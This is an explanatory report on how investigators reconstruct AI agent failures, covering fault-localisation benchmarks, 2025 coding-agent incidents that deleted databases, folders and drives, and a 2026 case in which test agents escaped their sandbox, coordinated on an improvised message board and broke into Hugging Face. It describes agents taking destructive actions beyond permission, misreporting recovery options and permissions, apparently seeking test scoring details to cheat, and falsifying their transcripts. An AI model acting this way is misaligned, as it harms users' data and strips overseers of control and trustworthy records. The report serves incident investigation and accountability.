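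The labels in TraceElephant are uncertain too. Before the three experts discussed their differences, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The choice also depends on the definition. Suppose one agent misreads the price at step 2, and a second agent, whose job is to check refunds, approves it at step 4. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 2 is decisive, but Chen and colleagues would choose step 4 because the system could still have recovered until then. A company deciding what to repair would want to know about both steps.

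### Planted errors and natural ones

Some recent scores are much higher. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty record from the others in a run. The program found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of the 6,257 runs in Who&When Pro, a collection in which researchers had planted the errors.

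On TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally, the same method scored 27.1%, and random guessing scored 8.7%. Part of the gap comes from TraceElephant's longer runs. Who&When Pro has about six records per run, whereas *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps, and a maximum of 59, in TraceElephant's multi-agent runs. RecordRoute also read only outputs and tool results, shortened to 800 characters per record, so its score is not a measure of what a trained program could do with full inputs.

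Planted errors may also be easier to recognise. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in Who&When Pro, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the faulty steps, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns of wording that have little to do with the mistake. It also adapts poorly to unfamiliar software. When the researchers tested it on each of eight agent frameworks after training it on the other seven, it found 49.0% of the faulty steps. Always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%. The shop should therefore not expect 90% accuracy on its own agent's logs.

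These methods can still help narrow the search for the faulty step. On 126 natural failures from the CatchBench collection, RecordRoute's first choice was correct 37.5% of the time, and its first three choices included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. An investigator could test each of the three with 20 unchanged and 20 altered replays, which would take 120 model calls if each replay generated only the next response.

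## What could not be reconstructed from the coding-agent failures of 2025?

The best-known agent failures of 2025 involved coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the user's computer or on a vendor's servers. To test a suspected step by replay, an investigator needs the exact request that the harness sent at that step, but the public evidence from these failures contains no such request. Users and journalists pieced the events together from screenshots, terminal text and company statements, and often filled the gaps with the agent's own explanation.

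### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language and runs them on Replit's servers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his production database, which held the program's live data, although he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. He didn't see it happen. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) quotes a post in which he was still wondering whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now".

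Replit's servers held the database, its backups and whatever log Replit kept of the agent's commands. Lemkin had the chat and posted screenshots of it on X. According to SFist (2025), they show the agent calling its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and saying that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin questioned the agent about its reasons, and that it scored the damage at 95 out of 100 when prompted. Such later explanations are weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion itself is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it.

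The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, so at least one earlier version had survived. The claim about rollback also contradicts Replit's description of the feature, quoted in The Stack, which includes database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

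Nobody outside Replit can tell why the agent made these claims. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that it had made up the answer or didn't know what recovery options it had. A log of its tool calls would narrow this down. If the agent had asked for a list of backups and received an error, it drew a reasonable conclusion from a bad result, but if it made no such call, it had checked nothing. LatestLY accused the agent of lying in its headline, but an investigator could support that only by finding the correct answer in the agent's context.

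It is also unclear why the code freeze failed. Compaction may have removed the instruction, as it apparently did in the OpenClaw inbox case, or the model may have received it and deleted the database anyway. Only the request sent to the model before the deletion could show which happened.

Recovering the data can also destroy evidence. The Stack quotes a description in which a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". A user who restores a database this way could therefore lose the conversation in which the agent deleted it, unless they copy that conversation first.

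Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, NDTV reports. The news reports from that week contain the promise but no findings.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

The fullest public record comes from a smaller loss. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on Windows. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move its files to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", and the files disappeared. Gupta filed a bug report. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to that report and to a text file purportedly containing the whole terminal session.

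The engineer Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, read the transcript and set out the main steps. Together with WinBuzzer's account and the commands that commenters quoted, they give this sequence:

| Step | What the agent did | What happened to the files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried to create the new folder next to the current one, and continued as if it had succeeded | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files left the current folder, but its subfolders stayed |
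| 3 | Moved the subfolders separately | They left too |
| 4 | Listed the current folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete | Unknown |
| 5 | Tried to bring everything back after Gupta couldn't find the new folder | Nothing came back |

The agent's account stopped matching the facts between steps 1 and 2. It had no evidence that the new folder existed, and could have checked with one command to list the parent folder. WinBuzzer, following Gupta's own analysis, calls this a missing "read-after-write" check. The agent did make a check at step 4, but it looked at the source folder, which would be empty whether the move had succeeded or all the files had been lost.

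According to Gupta, the files were lost because Windows renames a file when it is moved to a folder that doesn't exist. Each file would have been given the same new name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. Most news reports repeated this explanation. But Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and had used AI to help with the analysis, so the explanation is itself partly model output.

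Programmers disputed this explanation on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that a file called "anuraag_xyz project" should then have survived beside the original folder, and that the output of the later commands shows no such file. Another wrote that Windows stops with an error when told to move several files to a single file name. If so, the files should have stayed where they were, yet the agent later found the folder empty. A third claimed that the move would have created the missing folder. Others guessed that Gemini CLI's restrictions on working outside the project folder had interfered.

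These are claims by strangers on a forum, though anyone with a Windows computer can test some of them. The test would have to reproduce how Gemini CLI passed the command to Windows. One commenter said that the `move` command asks before overwriting a file when a person types it, but not when it runs from a batch file.

Even the agent's statement that the folder command failed is an inference. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which carries a report by the news site Mashable, quotes the agent as saying that the command "likely failed silently". The command's exit code, or a Windows log of every file the commands renamed or deleted, would have been better evidence. Google, which received the requests to the model, did not respond to Mashable before publication. By the time Vanlightly wrote about the case, Gupta's post had been deleted.

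### What a coding agent stores on the user's computer

Many coding agents save a transcript of each session on the machine where they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, keeps its transcripts in the user's home folder, under `.claude/projects`. They are in a format called JSONL, in which each line of a text file is a separate record. A simplified line might look like this:

```
{"time":"2026-10-01T14:02:07Z","session":"9b2d","tool":"Bash","command":"npm test"}
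```

A Claude Code session transcript includes the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of each command. Sub-agents have their own files. In 2025 Claude Code by default deleted a session's transcript after 30 days without activity, so a user who discovered a missing folder two months after the session would probably have had no transcript to examine.

The transcript also lacks several things that an investigator would want:

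- It does not contain the exact context for each response, and for recent models it may hold an encrypted block in place of the reasoning.
- It contains what a command printed, which can differ greatly from what the command did. The standard delete command on Macs and Linux, `rm`, prints nothing about the files it removes successfully.
- It contains nothing from the provider's side, such as changes that the server made to the request.

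The agent normally runs under the user's own account, so it can edit or delete its transcript like any other file there.

AgentDFIR, an open-source program, collects these transcripts for investigators. It has parsers for 12 products, because each stores its sessions in its own way. It hashes every file while copying it, checks whether a running agent changed the file during the copy, and records any file it could not read. It then gives each action one of six labels:

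| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | A person asked for the action |
| Reported | The model said that it happened |
| Observed | The transcript contains a tool call for it |
| Corroborated | A separate log from the computer or network confirms it |
| Contradicted | Such a log shows that it did not happen |
| Unknown | There is too little evidence |

Under this scheme, the Replit agent's claim to have destroyed all versions of the database would count only as "reported". Gemini CLI's command to create the folder would be "observed", but that would not establish that the folder ever existed. AgentDFIR also compares the transcript with operating system logs and can list programs that the agent started without a matching entry in the transcript. Most home computers don't keep such detailed logs unless somebody has turned them on, so AgentDFIR could not have settled what happened to Gupta's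 files.

Another of its commands shows which session wrote each line of a standing-instructions file and whether a person's request or a tool result triggered the change. If an agent has obeyed a strange rule for weeks, an investigator could use this to find out whether the rule came from a web page.

AgentTrace combines logs that a company already collects, including OpenTelemetry spans, network traffic, and records of tool servers and issued tokens, into one timeline. It searches the timeline for six attack patterns using fixed rules instead of a language model, so an investigator can trace each finding to particular events. Its developers tested it only on synthetic data. AgentDFIR can also generate synthetic incidents, and its description reports no results from real cases. The two are easy to confuse because AgentTrace's package on the Python software index is named `agentdfir`.

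### Home folders deleted by a single command

Storing the transcript in the home folder is a problem when that folder is what the agent deletes. In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old project. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, means the user's entire home folder, and the options make the command delete folders and their contents without asking first.

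The command is public because the user gave a log to Claude, which found the line and quoted it in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced. According to a copy of the Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, Claude then listed what such a command would delete, including the desktop, the documents and `~/.claude`, the folder that holds the session transcripts. Claude predicted these losses from the command, so the list doesn't establish what was actually deleted. The accounts also differ on whether the whole Mac was wiped, as the post reports, or most of it, as Willison reports. If the deletion reached `~/.claude`, the log must have survived somewhere else, perhaps as text still visible in the terminal window.

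The public evidence does not show why the agent added `~/`. The model may have generated a wrong argument, or it may have meant to remove a folder inside the project that was literally named `~` and had been created by an earlier mistake. In the second case, an earlier listing in its context would contain that folder name. The command alone also does not show whether the user approved it or had let Claude Code run commands without asking.

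The user had asked for a clean-up of one project, and the computer carried out the command as written. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs, describes the agent as doing exactly what the user told it, but that is true only of the computer. Docker's article also covers an October 2025 case, reported on GitHub by a user named Wolak, in which Claude Code wiped files on an Ubuntu computer. The log contained "Permission denied" lines, which identify what a delete command failed to remove, so an investigator would have learned more about the files that survived than about the ones that were deleted. Attempts to recover the disk failed.

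A user of Cursor, another coding tool, lost a home folder on 13 August 2025 at about 14:30. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a report by fegome90-cmd, gives the exact versions of Cursor and macOS but not where the command came from. The user is sure only that they did not type it, and writes that the AI appears to have "injected or suggested" it during troubleshooting. A surviving transcript would show whether the command came from a tool call by the agent. The Mac's record of commands typed in the terminal could help rule out the user, but it is normally stored in the home folder too.

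### Antigravity and the empty drive

Google launched Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents, on 18 November 2025. Within weeks it had wiped the D: drive of a photographer in Greece, identified as Tassos M in The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He had been building a program to sort photographs into folders by rating. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and he couldn't recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive.

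Tassos had the text in Antigravity's console, which he showed in a YouTube video. Google had whatever the program had sent to its servers. The published explanation came from the agent, which said that a command to clear the project's cache "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive. The word "appears" suggests that the agent inferred this afterwards from the text of its session.

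That explanation leaves at least two possibilities. The model may have written the wrong path, or it may have written the right one and the harness, the software between the model and Windows, may have cut it short, for instance at a space in a folder's name. An investigator could tell these apart by comparing the arguments of the tool call with the command Windows received, but The Register's report contains neither. The difference matters because a better model would not fix a fault in the harness.

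The agent's account of its permissions was also unreliable. When Tassos asked, it said he "absolutely did not" give it permission to delete the drive. He had not asked it to delete the drive, but he had turned on Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without asking the user. An investigator would therefore need the settings in force at the time as well as the chat. Google told The Register that it was "actively investigating".

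### Kiro and the AWS outage

In the last case, which involves Amazon's coding agent Kiro, Amazon holds practically all the evidence. In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in 2026, citing Amazon employees, that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on.

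In a statement reported by The Decoder, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. GeekWire quotes Amazon as arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The two accounts can both be true. The outage required a role that permitted the deletion and a decision to delete, and Amazon's explanation deals mainly with the role. To judge the decision, an outsider would need the engineer's request to Kiro, the context in which Kiro chose to delete, any approval the engineer gave, and the cloud's audit log. If that log identified only the engineer's role, Kiro's session record would be the only proof of who or what issued the command.

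Amazon probably has most of this information. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon produced an internal report, and the company says it reviews incidents through a process called Correction of Error even when customers notice nothing. It has published its conclusions but not the records behind them.

The Financial Times reported two incidents, and Amazon's statements about the second are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, Amazon initially said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a later blog post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It may mean that an event took place inside the company without affecting AWS, but it did not say what the event was in either statement.

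### The missing records compared

| Record | Replit | Gemini CLI | Claude Code (December) | Antigravity | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | Partly quoted by the user | In the terminal text | User's summary | User's summary | Not public |
| Context for each model response | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| The damaging command | Agent's account | In the terminal text | Quoted from a log | Agent's description | Not public |
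| Its effect | Vendor confirmed the deletion | Disputed | No list of lost files | User's observation | Vendor's summary |
| Permission | Code freeze, perhaps missing from the context | Unclear | Unclear | Turbo mode | Role too broad, details not public |
| Log independent of the agent | With Replit, if it exists | None public | None public | None public | With Amazon |

The context is missing in every case, but the cases differ in who could supply the other records. Replit and Amazon ran the systems that the agents damaged, so they could have kept independent logs of the effects. When an agent runs on a user's own computer, the model provider receives the requests but can't see what a command does to the disk, and the user sees the damage but doesn't have the requests.

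### What the vendors changed

Replit made the most visible changes. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change the code. He also pointed out that users could already restore a backup with one click. This had not helped Lemkin much, because the agent told him that no backup existed, so users need to be able to find the restore button without asking the agent.

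Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production systems. On Cursor's forum, a staff member recommended existing settings, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or limiting it to a list of approved commands. Google continued to receive reports of destroyed drives. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's developer forum claims that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July 2026.

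The announced changes prevent damage or help to undo it, but none gives users a better record of what the agent received or did, so the next investigation could have the same gaps.

### Which failures become public

These cases are not a representative sample. Each became known because a user posted about it or, in Kiro's case, because employees talked to a newspaper. Incident databases have the same selection bias. The AI Incident Database lists a single news report for the Gemini CLI case, and that report retells Gupta's post. The OECD's incident monitor also collects its cases from the news.

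The reported cases can't show how often coding agents destroy data or which vendor's product is safest, because some failures are more likely to become public than others. An empty drive is easy to notice, and an agent that confesses to "gross incompetence" makes a good headline, but a wrong figure that an agent puts in a spreadsheet is hard to notice and unlikely to make the news. Users who had backups have less reason to complain in public, and companies have good reasons to stay silent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is informative only if its incident reports record when an agent was involved.

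The sample may also make the evidence look worse than it usually is. Three of the five main cases happened on personal computers, where detailed system logs are rare. A company that monitors its employees' machines might have been able to list every file that Gemini CLI moved, but it might never have made the incident public.

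## What evidence was missing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The coding-agent failures of 2025 left outsiders with screenshots and terminal text. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had stored the agents' transcripts with their full reasoning, and Hugging Face had kept detailed logs. Three groups of investigators published reports, but these still leave gaps.

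OpenAI was using the ExploitGym tasks to measure how well its models can attack software, in an environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They cooperated through a message board they had improvised on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the board and 700 that joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were behind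 it.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read all of it to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which the company says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis.

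A longer timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had taken over a machine outside both companies and directed the attack from there. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, and its investigators then matched the commands in them to entries in Hugging Face's own logs. The real number of actions may be higher because the recovered logs were incomplete.

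The number of actions is also a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the request. An investigator who counted those requests without reading their arguments would have wrongly concluded that they caused damage.

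Hugging Face had the least evidence about why the agents attacked. As far as it could infer, they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, could read the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and that many already believed their own tasks were impossible. Either motive would explain why agents downloaded datasets related to the test, so Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from the downloads. Hugging Face's summary also refers to a single agent. When hundreds of agents send commands through the same outside machine, the commands may not show how many agents there are.

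### How the two inquiries met

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with its package server. Nothing in the alert linked the activity to Hugging Face.

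On 20 July OpenAI's staff searched files that agents had stored in someone's account at another company (Organization 1 in the report). They found Hugging Face credentials there and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server.

None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones, and OpenAI's report doesn't identify the two that matched. The login for the Organization 1 account had been exposed too. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but an outsider who had broken into the package server could have produced the same trace. All three are much less likely to have matched by coincidence. The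 report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed the hostname. If it was before 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have connected the inquiries four days sooner.

OpenAI had evidence of its own well before that, but nobody had put it together. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed under the load, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, one day before agents got onto the internet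 again.

### Which agent wrote which message

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential which workload had left a message there. OpenAI doesn't say how much this slowed its inquiry, though it names poor attribution as one of the risks its network controls were meant to address.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents could still write on the board that appeared on 8 July with only the permissions for installing packages, and they signed their messages with names they had made up. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board and a later one with the same task both used versions of it. If each run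 had needed its own token to write to the server, investigators could have identified the author of each message from the server's log.

Without such a token, the investigators had to identify a message's author by searching the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote it. This works only if the collection includes the author's transcript.

### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

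Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. On the first visit, at the end of July, they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. Late on the last day they received the contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

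OpenAI had assembled the set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, so it could have missed agents that helped in other ways. To find out how much was missing, the researchers checked the transcripts against the board, which was a separate record. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst found the agents that wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully for the same fifteen and found the agents that wrote six.

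OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. After allowing for authors the search had missed, it concluded that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had earlier said that assembling the complete data would take much longer, and the researchers had agreed to publish with incomplete data. After the test, OpenAI invited them back to work on a fuller set.

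The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found with a simple text search for traces of the board. Together with the earlier ones, this made about 1,300. The researchers drew another 100 messages, this time on any subject. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and, for six more, the agent but not the action. (The report's table lists seven more instead of six and adds up to 101, so one of its counts is wrong.)

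The last column below shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved each result, as a 95% confidence interval.

| Transcripts | Messages checked | Author in the set | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 on the attack | 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
| About 285 | The same 15, searched again by OpenAI | 6 (40%) | 16–68% |
| About 285 | About 300 on the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |

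Fifteen messages were enough to show that the selected set of transcripts was badly incomplete, but too few to show whether it held a tenth of the activity or almost half. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, which is slightly more than a sample of 100 can establish. Because many transcripts have pieces missing, they estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

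These figures cover only the message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using it would be missing from both the transcripts and the list used to check them. Some agents also passed files to each other through outside services, though the researchers' scans suggest that this was a small part of the traffic. Even 1% of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages is more than 600, so the sample could easily have missed a few agents that did something serious but wrote little.

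The researchers could not put the agents' larger projects in order until they had the fuller set. They also discovered only then that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

### What the final set still lacked

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from steps where an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, this method puts step 105 at 14:02:30. But if step 101 was a command that ran for eight minutes, step 105 actually came after 14:08.

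The researchers tested the method by hiding times they knew and estimating them from the times on either side. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in stretches with no known times. An investigator can use the estimates to establish when the attack grew, but often not which of two agents acted first. An ordinary tracing library would have recorded the time of every tool call.

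Other parts of the transcripts had disappeared. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and resetting a container erased the most recent activity from both the agent's memory and its transcript. The messages on the board survived. One agent found its own messages there and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The researchers estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board.

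Some transcripts also stop too early. Three of the 100 sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their author's transcript ended. The researchers don't know how many transcripts this affects. They also can't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. An AI analyst identified eleven agents as the main coordinators, and all of them had stopped by then. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. A log from the system that starts and stops OpenAI's tests could probably show whether that happened.

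Wijk and colleagues had even less evidence from the weeks before the attack. OpenAI told them that on 6 July it had switched to a new copy of the package server, which erased all the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's own report says that on 5 July it took the compromised server offline and "preserved its storage". Both statements could be true if OpenAI kept the old server's disks and started the new one empty, in which case the old messages may still exist. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. For that period, they had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

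The later board may not be intact either. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, and they consider it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as the researchers could tell, these were all small, obvious tests. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

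The researchers also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a sensible precaution, and told them that its own researchers had no access either. They therefore couldn't restart an agent from the point where it found the board to see how often it joined in, or whether it would have done so with a task it could solve. They suggest that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they infer this from the agents' reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI kept the model's files in restricted storage, so it could still run such tests.

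Readers of the published report have less evidence than its authors had. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures, such as the length of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

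The three reconstructions also depend on one another. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on Wijk and colleagues' findings for its own report. The reports don't always agree where they overlap. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working credentials that day.

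### AI analysts in a real inquiry

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked selected passages by hand.

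The researchers estimate that this used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the researchers took no payment. OpenAI also had to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Its safety filters initially interfered with the work, as the commercial providers' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI let the researchers use the model without them. An outside investigator without the vendor's help would have faced the same token limit and filters.

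The researchers call their analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the falsified entries, and a later search designed to find them missed the agent that had founded the board, even though that agent had produced some of them. The figure of 7% is therefore probably too low.

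The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agents on the message board had approved the change.

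GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack it was analyzing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed. A model from another developer could have repeated some of the searches as a check, but OpenAI would have had to permit this because the transcripts were confidential.

An AI analyst also did the tracing behind the estimate of completeness. The researchers could check this work more easily than judgments about whether an agent was being deceptive, which take much more context. A claim that a certain action wrote a certain message is either right or wrong, and when OpenAI repeated the early test, it found message authors that the analyst had missed. Even so, the researchers say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

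### What OpenAI found in its older logs

The Hugging Face inquiry led OpenAI to review its agents' earlier activity. Its technical report already describes how one agent used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and how others used six more on 26 May to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, so it does not cover the May activity.

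Two months after the incident, OpenAI was still searching its logs and expected the work to take months. A person briefed on the matter estimated that it had found about two dozen incidents by the middle of September 2026, and the number was still rising, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times on 25 September. By 1 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

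The people affected could wait a long time to be told. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health portal in June, and he criticised the company for being slow to notify the authorities (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*, 2026). If the portal's operators kept access logs for only 90 days, entries from early June would have expired by then.

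OpenAI also disclosed on 25 September that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, but declined to say when. Before using the images for training, it had removed the details that could link them to their owners, so it says it can't tell which users to inform. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked, citing the volume of data it had to assess.

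Outsiders found some of the activity before OpenAI reported it. Transluce, a non-profit research group, described how agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Outsiders often can't confirm that such agents came from OpenAI, because OpenAI holds the transcripts.

Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have had similar incidents, according to Khaleej Times. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and link to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. An investigator at any of these companies may therefore need to look for messages between agents whose transcripts nobody has read together.
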